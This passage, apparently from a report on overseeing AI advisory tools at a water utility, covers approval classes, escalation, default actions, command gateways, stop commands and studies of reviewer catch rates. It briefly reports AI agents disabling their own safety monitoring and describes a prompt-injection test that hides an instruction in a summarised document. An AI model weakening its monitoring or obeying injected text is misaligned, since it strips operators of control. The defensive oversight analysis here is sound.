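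Small changes can add up to a large one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the harm from an unreviewed action as $h(1 + \beta a)$, where $a$ is the share of actions that go unreviewed and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors build on earlier errors. If $\beta$ is zero, the company should review everything or nothing, depending on whether $h$ exceeds the cost of a review, $c_r$. If $\beta$ is positive and $h$ is below $c_r$, the cheapest unreviewed share is

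$$a^* = \frac{c_r - h}{2\beta h},$$

provided that this falls between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, harm per action is only a third of the review cost, and it still pays to review about a fifth of the actions.

Spot checks may miss a slow drift, though. A tool that lowers a tank's overnight minimum by one percentage point a week will take it from 60% to 40% in 20 weeks, but a reviewer who looked at any single week would see only a trivial change. The European rail rule addresses this by having the railway assess all safety-related changes since the last full assessment together. A utility can do the same by comparing each setting with its last reviewed value, instead of last week's, and requiring approval once the difference passes a limit.

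### Classes to fix by rule

The cost test should therefore decide only between logging and operator approval. Even there, the possible loss should be modest and fall on the company, and the tool should have a record in similar conditions. Written rules should settle the rest:

- An action that the company cannot undo, or that could injure people or cut off their supply, needs a supervisor or second person.
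- A change to alarms, operating limits, protection equipment or the AI model needs an engineering change review. (Official advice against using language models for safety decisions points in the same direction.)
- In conditions that the tool has not met before, advice that would normally only be logged goes to the operator.

Guidance for AI agents makes a similar distinction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to ask a person if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a budget. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the agent must ask before an irreversible action even when it is confident of success. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for those that are novel, irreversible or high-impact. It also recommends a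 maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the company slows the system down, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. The paper does not list moving recommendations to a lower approval level as a remedy, although that would be the easiest way to clear a backlog.

Fixed rules will sometimes require staff to wake a superintendent unnecessarily. If that happens often, the company should change which recommendations need a superintendent's approval, with an engineer's written reasons, rather than leave the night shift to make exceptions.

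### How nuclear plants and chemical works screen changes

Both industries screen lasting changes to a plant rather than its hour-by-hour operation, so their rules are mainly a model for reviewing engineering changes. Nuclear companies follow section 50.59 of title 10, published in the eCFR as *Changes, tests, and experiments*. A company may change its plant or procedures without the NRC's prior approval only if the technical specifications in its licence stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. Four concern more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of malfunctions or the consequences of either. The other four cover new types of accident, new results of a malfunction, limits on the barriers that hold back radioactive material, and departures from the calculation methods in the plant's safety report. A change that meets any one criterion requires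 a licence amendment, regardless of potential savings.

Few changes are evaluated against the eight criteria. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), companies carried out about 475 initial screenings per reactor each year and only about five full evaluations. Most of the sorting therefore happened in the initial screening, the quickest step, which the companies performed themselves.

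The Inspector General was investigating a case at San Onofre in California. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at two reactors there in 2010 and 2011. It had concluded that the replacement did not need a licence amendment, except for some changes to technical specifications. This was normal practice, and 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced theirs under section 50.59. In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found that tubes had worn by rubbing against each other, and in June 2013 the company announced that it would close both reactors permanently.

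NRC inspectors sampled the screening paperwork in 2009 and found nothing wrong. Specialists who examined it after the shutdown found gaps, including at least 14 changed calculation methods that the screening did not mention. A former NRC regional official told the Inspector General that the company should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, defended the rule, arguing that section 50.59 sets a threshold for regulatory review and is not a check on whether a design works. The screening did not cover the design error because nobody had recognised it.

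The two views are compatible. An application would have brought more engineers to the design, but nobody can show that they would have found the error. For AI advice, the defence is the more worrying view, because it means a screening can follow the rule and still miss an error that nobody suspects. Staff who classify an action by the outcome the tool predicts will repeat the tool's mistakes, so the first of the four questions is based on the assumption that the advice is wrong.

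In July 2026 the NRC proposed a larger role for risk calculations. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let a company use calculated changes in the frequency of core damage and of large early radioactive releases to show that a change meets neither the criterion on accident frequency nor the one on the likelihood of malfunctions. The company would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection), and the other six criteria would still apply. The nuclear industry spent decades developing these models, while a water utility with six months of data on a new tool has nothing comparable to put into the cost test.

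The threshold for approval is much lower at American chemical plants. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal workplace safety standard, requires written procedures for managing any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, however small, unless it is a "replacement in kind" that meets the design specification. Before making the change, the company must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change* expressly includes temporary repairs. It would be useful for rules on AI advice to cover temporary changes too, since a temporary bypass can easily outlast the shift that approved it.

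### How advice ends up in the wrong class

Replacements in kind are exempt from management-of-change review. OSHA (2006) answered a question about a maintenance manager who had reviewed a change and decided that it was a replacement in kind. The management-of-change paragraph did not require the company to keep a file proving this, although the company still had to keep information about the equipment. A mislabelled change could therefore skip review with no record of why. The European rail rule is stricter, because a railway must document its reasons even when it decides that a change is not significant. A utility should likewise document its reasons for every action that it classes as log only.

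New versions of AI models are especially likely to be wrongly labelled as replacements "in kind". A replacement pump that meets the specification should behave like the old one, but a retrained model can have the same inputs, screens and average accuracy as its predecessor and still produce different recommendations in a drought. Every new version should therefore go through engineering change review, though the review need not always take weeks. The NRC's July proposal would let companies adopt some new calculation methods without prior approval if they test them under a programme that the agency has approved. A utility could likewise agree on a fixed set of difficult past days, run each new version on them, and reserve the longer review for versions whose recommendations change.

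Wording causes other mistakes. "Optimise alarm settings" may mean raising the limit at which an operator learns that a tank is overflowing, even though it sounds like routine tuning. A plan belongs in the class of its most serious step, since a twelve-step plan may contain eleven pump changes and one valve closure that cuts off a district. Advice to do nothing is also easy to file as "log only", although the authority table requires the operator's approval for it during a safety alarm.

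An action can also belong in a higher class when conditions change. Stopping a pump may be harmless in March but leave a hilltop district without water in August, when demand is high and a second pump is out for repair. Each action's classification should therefore state the conditions it assumes, such as the season, the tank level and the equipment available, and the recommendation should move up a class when those conditions don't hold.

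An engineer and an operator can assign the classes together. Neither the supplier nor the manager who gains from the savings should assign them, because both benefit from fewer approvals. Anyone on shift may move a recommendation up a class immediately. Moving it down should require an engineering change review, since a lower class removes a check from every later recommendation of the same kind.

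## How a recommendation reaches its reviewer

An authority table and a set of classes determine who must approve a recommendation. The recommendation must reach that person in time, with enough information to judge it, and the equipment must not move in the meantime. Escalation is the part of this route that passes a recommendation to a reviewer with more authority or expertise when a stated condition occurs or a time limit runs out.

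At 17:20 on a hot afternoon, the invented water utility's AI tool recommends starting pump 2 at a hilltop station because the district's tank is at 52% and falling by about 12 percentage points an hour. The utility keeps the bottom 35% of the tank for firefighting. On the tool's central forecast, the level reaches that reserve at about 18:45, but heavy demand could bring it there by 18:20. The operator on shift must approve starting a pump.

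### The states of a recommendation

The software that carries recommendations should keep each one in a single state at a time, so anyone in the control room can see who has to act next.

| State | What triggers the next step | Who gets a message | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | The request has every required field | Nobody yet | The tool repeats the same advice and fills the queue |
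| Checked against hard limits | A simple non-AI program finds the action within fixed limits, or blocks it | If blocked, the operator and the engineer responsible for the tool | The limits are out of date, or the check reads the same faulty sensor as the tool |
| Assigned | The approver accepts the request; after a time limit, it also goes to the deputy | The named approver, then the deputy | The roster is wrong, or the request goes to a shared inbox |
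| Acknowledged | The approver decides, or the expiry time passes | The deputy, who can stand down | Someone acknowledges only to silence the alert |
| Approved or refused | After an approval, a last check of conditions; a refusal closes the request | The operator and any crew near the equipment | Conditions change between the decision and the action |
| Executed | Field readings confirm the change | The approver and the operator | The command goes out but the pump does not start |
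| Expired | The default action begins | The approver, the deputy and the shift supervisor | A late "yes" sets off the original action as well |
| Withdrawn | None; new advice needs a new request | Everyone who received the request | A copy survives on another screen or in a queue |

Acknowledging a request means only that someone has taken it on, so acknowledgement and decision need separate timers. In the example, the operator has until 17:25 to acknowledge, and somebody has to decide by 18:00. If acknowledgement stopped both timers, an operator could silence the chime, take a telephone call and leave the tank to drain.

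The expiry time comes from working backwards from the earliest credible harm:

$$t_{\text{expiry}} = t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{effect}} - t_{\text{recovery}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{effect}}$ is how long the default action takes to work, and $t_{\text{recovery}}$ is how long staff need to notice that it has failed and try something else. The default action is what the system does when no reviewer answers in time. With harm possible at 18:20, five minutes for a pump to take effect and 15 minutes for recovery, the request expires at 18:00. If the utility had started from the central forecast of 18:45, the request would have stayed open until 18:25, when the tank might already have been drawing on its reserve.

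A refusal should be final unless conditions change. Otherwise, the tool could send the same advice to the deputy after the operator had refused it, and keep resending it until somebody agreed. The system should mark a recommendation as "executed" only after confirming its effect, for example with a flow reading for a pump, because a pump controller can accept a start command while the motor stays still.

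A recommendation to leave equipment alone goes through the same states. In that case, "executed" means the operator has recorded the decision and set a time to look again.

### What the request should contain

A reviewer should be able to decide from the request and a few independent readings, without having to reconstruct the problem. The pump request might look like this:

| Field | Pump request at 17:20 |
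|---|---|
| Proposed action | Start pump 2 now; leave pump 1 running |
| Reason | The tank is falling by 12 points an hour because demand is above forecast |
| Source data and age | Tank level, 2 minutes old; demand forecast, 80 minutes old; pump 2 "available", typed in by hand at 07:00 |
| Predicted effect | The tank stops falling within 5 minutes, then gains about 3 points an hour |
| Uncertainty | Without pump 2, the tank reaches its fire reserve between 18:20 and 19:15 |
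| Alternatives | Open the link to the neighbouring district, or wait and check again at 17:40 |
| Expiry time | 18:00 |
| Default action | Return the station to its old level controller, which starts pump 2 whenever the tank is below 45% |

The most important entry here is the one someone typed at seven in the morning. If pump 2 has gone out for repair since then, both the recommendation and the default action will fail. An operator who sees the entry will phone the crew first, and if the pump is under repair, there is still plenty of time to open the link to the next district. If the request had read only "Start pump 2, confidence 94%", the operator would not have seen the problem until the default action failed too.

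Grid companies already have to flag data of this kind. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of what their procedures may look for: values outside a prescribed range, measurements that have not updated within a set time, values entered by hand over the telemetry, and anything else that looks invalid or suspect. The companies must show control-room staff the quality of the data, for instance with colour codes. An AI tool can easily drop these flags when it turns the readings into a recommendation, so the review request has to include them.

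The reason given for a recommendation should name readings that the reviewer can check. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its advice. Joint guidance from American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, leaves open whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology. It suggests training staff to validate AI output against other sources, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. An operator can check "tank level down 4 points since 17:00" against a second gauge, but "unusual demand pattern detected" names no reading to check.

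Uncertainty is most useful when it is expressed in the units of the decision. From a time range such as "between 18:20 and 19:15", the operator can work out how long there is to telephone someone. This can't be worked out from a percentage, and it is often unclear whether the percentage refers to the forecast, the action or the whole plan.

### When the tool should ask for more help

The company assigns classes before the tool goes live, but some reasons to involve a person arise only while it is running. Run-time triggers add a review, or move a recommendation to a more senior reviewer, when something about the particular case looks wrong. The usual triggers are low confidence, unfamiliar conditions and a conflict with another tool.

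Low confidence is the easiest to program and the easiest to trust too much. A model trained on mild winters can still be confident in a hard frost, so unfamiliar conditions need a separate test, which compares current inputs with the training data. Checking each input against its own range is not enough. Suppose that temperature and water demand normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. Today the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and demand is 1.5 below. Neither figure is remarkable, but the combination is. A standard measure of distance for two such inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with correlation $r$ is

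$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2 r z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - r^2}.$$

It gives 22.5 for this day, compared with 2.5 for a day when both are 1.5 above average. If the data follow a normal distribution, about 29% of days lie further out than 2.5, but only roughly one in 77,000 lies beyond 22.5. A meter may have failed, or half the district may be away on holiday, so someone should check before the tool adjusts the pumps.

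When two tools make conflicting recommendations, a person should review them even if both tools report high confidence. If the pump tool recommends raising the pressure in a district and a leak-detection tool recommends lowering it, the reviewer should get both recommendations in one request.

Triggers also produce false alarms, which can outnumber the real ones. Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations a day, of which 2% are wrong. A trigger that catches three-quarters of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the good ones will send about 13 cases a day to a reviewer, and only three will be wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask companies to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

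### Teaching software when to hand over

A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for how good the reviewer is. "Learning to defer", a branch of machine learning, does so by training a system to decide whether the model or a person should handle each case. In its simplest form, it applies the earlier test of whether review is worthwhile to each case. The system hands a case over if the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than the cost of the person's time, measured as a share of the cost of an error. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases of a certain kind and the operator in 15%, the model keeps them, however low its confidence. If the model is wrong 4% of the time and an operator who knows about today's maintenance is wrong only 1% of the time, the operator should get the case as long as the operator's time costs less than 3% of the cost of an error.

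A utility may lack the data to train learned deferral. The system has to learn from cases that record the model's answer, the person's answer and the right answer, and there may be none for a burst main in a hard frost. The person's error rate also changes with the hour and the workload. The test compares only accuracy, and a better average does not give a plant the authority to skip a licensed operator's consent. A utility can reasonably use learned deferral to send extra cases for review, but should not use it to exempt cases that its classes already cover.

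Grid researchers have tested a related skill, knowing when to call for help if calls are scarce. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) described a contest with 100 participants on a simulated grid. Each agent ran the grid for a simulated week in five-minute steps, switching lines, rearranging substations and changing generation. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The agent could also send the operator an alarm that named one of three regions.

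Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which grew by 1.5 units a day while the agent raised no alarms, up to a maximum of three. An agent that had used its whole budget had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. The designers set the ideal warning at 35 minutes before a failure, because an operator needs time to study the problem. They ignored alarms raised less than ten minutes or more than an hour ahead. An agent that got through the week scored 100 on alarms, and one that failed without a valid alarm scored minus 200. An agent that named the wrong region lost a third of the points for a valid alarm.

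The best two agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 test weeks. The winner gave valid warning of five of its eight failures, and the runner-up gave valid warning of four of its eight. In all three of the winner's misses, the last alarm came ten minutes before the collapse, which was too late to count. In one January week, the runner-up sent its last alarm too early, 75 minutes before the collapse, and then had too little budget left to send another.

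The winner and the runner-up differed mainly in what set off an alarm. The winner searched up to four steps ahead for a sequence of actions that would clear an overload, and called the operator only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more readily to any overload. It had less than one unit of budget 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

Marot and colleagues then attached a simple rule to two other agents, which raised an alarm if one line was out and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acted, the rule gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. With a capable agent it did so in only 10, because the agent often cleared the overload itself after the needless alarm had used up budget. Simulating the loss of vulnerable lines in advance raised the figures to 21 and 13. A trigger that suits one version of a tool can therefore raise needless alarms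 with a better version, so a company that upgrades the tool should also retest its triggers.

No human operators took part in the contest, so the results do not show whether a real operator would have used the warnings well. The budget and the 35 minutes were the designers' assumptions. The results are still a reason not to rely on run-time triggers alone. The best agent gave no usable warning of three in eight failures, so rules need to require review of the most important recommendations, whether or not the software flags them.

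### How many requests one reviewer can handle

The contest allowed about one and a half alarms a day. A control room may receive far more review requests, and the delay grows faster than the workload.

Suppose that requests arrive at random, 12 an hour on average, and that one reviewer takes four minutes over each. The reviewer is busy for 48 minutes in the hour, or 80% of the time, which sounds manageable. The simplest model of such a queue, known as M/M/1, has one server, random arrivals and randomly varying service times. If $\lambda$ is the number of arrivals an hour, $\mu$ the number that the reviewer could handle and $\rho = \lambda/\mu$, the chance of waiting longer than $t$ hours before the review even starts is

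$$P(W > t) = \rho\, e^{-(\mu - \lambda)t}.$$

With $\lambda = 12$, $\mu = 15$ and $t = 1/6$ hour (ten minutes), this comes to $0.8 \times e^{-0.5}$, or about 49%.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait before review | Review starts after more than 10 minutes | Decision takes more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 minutes | 9% | 22% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 49% | 61% |
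| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 79% | 85% |

The last column is the one to compare with an expiry time, because a reviewer must decide a request before it expires, not just open it. At 12 requests an hour, most would miss a ten-minute limit. At 14 an hour, the average wait would rise from 16 minutes to nearly an hour.

If including the source data and alternatives in each request cut the average review from four minutes to three, the share of requests waiting over ten minutes at 12 an hour would fall from 49% to 16%. Pressing reviewers to finish four-minute reviews in three would reduce waits equally but lead to worse decisions. With reviews still averaging four minutes, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the share to about 1%. If the two had separate queues of six requests an hour each, it would be 9%, because one reviewer could be idle while requests waited for the other. Staffing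 a second position around the clock is expensive, so most utilities will first try sending fewer requests.

The model underestimates waits in emergencies, when requests come in bunches. If a storm produces six in the same minute, the last waits 20 minutes even if the reviewer was free when it began. In the model, every request also stays in the queue until someone reaches it. Real requests expire and drop out, which shortens the queue, but only because default actions go ahead in place of decisions. A company that watches only the length of the queue could therefore think its reviewers are keeping up when they aren't. It should also count expiries and leave the reviewer time to watch the plant, since a reviewer who is busy with requests 80% of the time has only 12 minutes an hour for everything else.

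### Choosing what happens when nobody answers

Equipment can change state even when nobody touches it, so a default of "do nothing" may not leave things as they are. In the contest's simulated grid, a line disconnected itself if it stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes. An agent that raised an alarm only once the line was overloaded would have left the operator less than half of the 35 minutes that the designers thought a proper study needed.

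An engineer and an operator can choose a default for each kind of recommendation by working out how the plant would behave under each possible default until a qualified person could take over. They then pick the default with the mildest credible worst case, without relying on the tool's own forecast.

| Recommendation | If the equipment stays as it is | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Trim a pump's speed to save energy | A slightly higher bill | Leave the speed alone |
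| Start a pump because a tank is falling | The fire reserve runs low | Hand the station to its fixed level controller |
| Move a chemical dose outside its approved range | The water may become unsafe, but the change could make it so too | Hold the approved dose; if a separate analyser finds the water outside its limits, stop sending it out and supply customers from the tanks |
| Cut off a district after a suspected burst | Flooding, if the burst is real | Keep the supply on, send a crew and call the second superintendent |

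In the second row, the pump may well start, as the tool recommended, but it would start because of a fixed rule that engineers approved long before the tool was in use. If the default were to carry out the AI recommendation, a reviewer's silence would count as approval.

Defaults also work only for a limited time. The tanks in the third row might last a few hours, after which the utility has to treat water again or let the pressure fall. So each default needs its own time limit and someone to call before that limit, and the messages should continue until a person takes over.

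CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend failsafes that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, and thresholds for output quality below which a company stops using the AI system. Falling back works only if the older method is still usable. A level controller that nobody has tested since the AI tool was installed may have a seized relay or a limit set for a smaller district.

### No approval, no access

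A written rule that the tool must wait for approval offers little protection if the tool also has a password that lets it act without approval. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting AI control of operational technology without a human in the loop. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network and give the AI system no standing way back in. For the pump tool, a design along those lines would have three parts:

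1. The tool works on a copy of the plant data outside the control network. It can write a review request but holds no credentials for any equipment.
2. The reviewer approves or refuses in a separate program, which signs a record of the exact action.
3. A small gateway program, the only one of the three that can send commands to the pumps, compares each command with a signed approval, checks the hard limits again and sends the command once.

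An approval should state exactly what it permits, such as "Start pump 2, once, between 17:30 and 17:45, if the tank is below 60% and pump 1 is running", rather than just "Yes to pump 2". The conditions matter because the plant's state can change while people decide. If pump 1 has tripped by 17:40, the gateway rejects the command and the tool has to issue a new request. The same happens if the command is for a different pump or a second start, or if the tool has added a step to the plan since the reviewer read it.

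Text that the tool reads must not count as approval either. Tsipursky (2026), in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a test in which staff hide an instruction, perhaps disguised as a new company security policy, in an outside document that the agent has to summarise. The agent should treat the instruction as data. With a gateway in place, a tool that followed the hidden instruction could still send a misleading request, but it could not start a pump.

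This makes the gateway the most valuable target for an attacker. A faulty gateway could also block an urgent, properly approved command. Operators therefore need their ordinary controls to work without it.

### A stop command that reaches everything

Under the authority table, any operator on shift may switch off the AI tool. A button that only closes the tool's window could leave much still active, including approved commands waiting for their start time, subtasks the tool has passed to other programs, and timers that will trigger a default action.

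Tsipursky suggests a drill in which staff ask a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, then withdraw its permission halfway through, while a message to a supplier and an account update are still pending. Staff then check, without relying on the agent's own display, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid and the subtasks ended. Tsipursky also wants credentials to expire at the end of a maintenance window, and any delegated task to inherit the same limits. The column is an opinion piece about broadband networks and reports no results from such drills. Tsipursky made a similar case to water companies in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

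At the water utility, the stop command should go to the gateway first, so that it refuses every command that originated with the tool, including any from subtasks the staff have not found. Staff can then clear the queues. They need to take more care with timers, because cancelling all of them could also cancel the handover to the tank's level controller. A stop should trigger that handover at once.

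OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete when monitoring detects a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. In a water network, stopping partway through a sequence can be worse than either not starting it or completing it. For example, if the tool is moving a district from one supply main to another and is stopped after closing the old valve but before opening the new one, the district loses its supply. Plans with several steps should therefore mark the points where it is safe to stop, or order the steps so that supply stays on throughout. After any stop, the operator needs a list of the steps that have already taken effect, confirmed from field readings, and can then finish or reverse the sequence by hand.

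### Proving that the channel is alive

An empty review queue can mean there is nothing to review, or that requests have stopped arriving. Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, faced the same ambiguity with their alarms on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, apparently while processing a single alarm, and new data queued behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting measurements and could still send commands. The system had no way to alert operators that the alarm software had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that conditions were normal.

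The standby server did not restore the alarms. When the main server failed at 14:41, the system moved its programs to the standby, including the stalled alarm program, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The staff finished restarting the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

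Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, though none was carrying more than its rated load. A neighbouring company had telephoned at 14:32 about a brief trip on one of them, but a FirstEnergy operator had no alarm to confirm the report and dismissed it. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect that the alarm processor had failed, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

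American grid companies now have to guard against this failure. *TOP-010-1*, a NERC reliability standard, requires a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC puts the same duty on reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across several companies. One way to comply is to use a "heartbeat" monitor, which raises the alarm when a regular signal stops. The drafters dropped the word "independent" from the requirement, so the monitor may be part of the same system as the alarm processor, but NERC's rationale explains that the two must not fail at the same time.

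The heartbeat signal for AI recommendations should pass through every step that a recommendation does. A signal that shows only that a program is running would have looked normal at FirstEnergy at 15:08. Every minute, the utility could feed a known test case into the tool and send the resulting request through the limit check and the assignment step to the reviewer's screen, which would show when the last test request arrived. If three in a row failed to arrive, a separate device would sound an alarm in the control room, and the operators would go back to running the pumps without the tool. The tool should also report "no change recommended", with the time and the age of its data, so that the operator never has to interpret a blank screen.

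An automatic test can't show that the on-call deputy's phone works, so once a shift a person should answer a clearly labelled test request. After a restart, whoever did the work should call the control room and stay on the line until the operator confirms that a test request has appeared.

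## How well reviewers catch bad recommendations

The right operator can receive a recommendation in time, with every field filled in, and still approve it carelessly. The cost test for the water main assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of wrong recommendations, but in most experiments people catch fewer. Few of these experiments used licensed operators, so their results are more useful for identifying what weakens a check than for predicting how well a particular control room would do.

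### The flight-simulator studies

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka described two experiments on a simple flight simulator. In the first, 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right.

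Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, so excessive trust doesn't explain these errors. The aid still raised the overall score from 84 correct responses to 89, so a company that looked only at the average would call it a success and overlook the new kind of error.

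Students on a psychology course have little training and nothing at stake, so these rates are a poor guide to how operators perform in a control room. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports tests of airline pilots. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had never appeared, so an operator's sincere account of having checked is weak evidence that the check took place.

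### Professionals with a new advisory tool

The closest evidence on licensed staff also comes from pilots. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots in an A320 simulator and told them that a power cut had closed Hamburg, their destination. Eight pilots had a plain table of alternative airports, and another eight had the same table with recommendations that ranked Hanover first. Hanover looked sensible, but other Hamburg flights would also be diverting there, and the software did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the software considered only the information in the table.

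One of the eight pilots given the plain table chose Hanover without considering traffic. Six of the eight given recommendations did the same, and they were under no time pressure. The two who considered traffic had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. Four of the eight pilots in a third group, who saw coloured warnings but no recommendations, also made the mistake. The software had marked slightly wet runways at some other airports in red, and many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

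This result applies to control rooms better than the other results do. The participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and the advice was sound given the tool's data but missed something outside it, which is a likely way for AI advice to fail. But the groups were small, the tool was new to the pilots, and only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant.

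Evidence from grid control is much more limited. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT, a tool that advises operators how to protect the grid against the loss of a line or transformer. One experienced participant worked through seven scenarios in a replica control room, with and without the tool. ACAT often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and the participant resolved every scenario without doing so. The participant usually trusted the written procedures more than ACAT. They were also slower with the tool in four of the seven scenarios, partly because it identified substations by number instead of name.

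One participant is too few to estimate a catch rate, but the contrast with the pilots is still useful. Unnecessary cuts to supply go against what every grid operator learns, while diverting to Hanover broke no rule. Experienced reviewers may be good at rejecting advice that conflicts with their professional habits but much worse at rejecting bad advice that fits them.

### People who supervise AI agents

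The largest recent studies are about agents that work on computers. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

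An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for this checker as its default. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the checker missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Licensed operators should do better than the testers' 13.6%, because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and nobody had told them what the study measured. The decline during a session is more worrying, though it may be partly because the people who click fastest reach 50 requests soonest.

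In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

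A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive only briefly. They caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, too few for a control room to plan around. The confidence result matters more for operators because it means that asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor way to find weak reviews.

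### Why people miss errors

Reviewers seem to catch fewer errors when errors are rare. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven.

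| Study | How common the bad items were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, separate approvals | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with recommendations | 1 of 3 scenarios | 25% |
| Skitka, first experiment | 6 wrong instructions in 100 events | 35% |
| Anthropic | 1 request per session | 14% |

The table doesn't prove this pattern, because the tasks differ too much and the pilots don't fit it. But a good control-room tool might be wrong once in 500 recommendations, which would put it near the bottom of the table. People who are hunting for errors catch more of them, but they also block harmless actions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of an online game about spotting dangerous commands missed about a third of them, and blocked one particular harmless, routine command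 43% of the time.

Reviewers consider fewer options under time pressure. When a passenger had a heart attack in the pilots' simulator, many pilots considered only the first airport on the list. When Hamburg was closed and they had plenty of fuel, nearly all of them thought of options themselves, yet the recommendations in this scenario misled six of eight. The table they read lacked the same fact as the software, and more time does not help a reviewer who spends it on the same incomplete data.

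Skilled reviewers catch more errors but still miss many. In the programming study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden faults and beginners 17%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on teaching questions where the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes the skills reviewers need. Their evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work, and some of it is preliminary. The experiments above were too short to measure such a loss, so if it occurs, they underestimate how often reviewers miss errors.

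Incentives can also make approval the sensible choice for the operator. Suppose an operator thinks there is a probability $q$ that a recommendation is wrong. Refusal is the safer choice for the operator only if

$$q\,B_a > (1-q)\,B_r,$$

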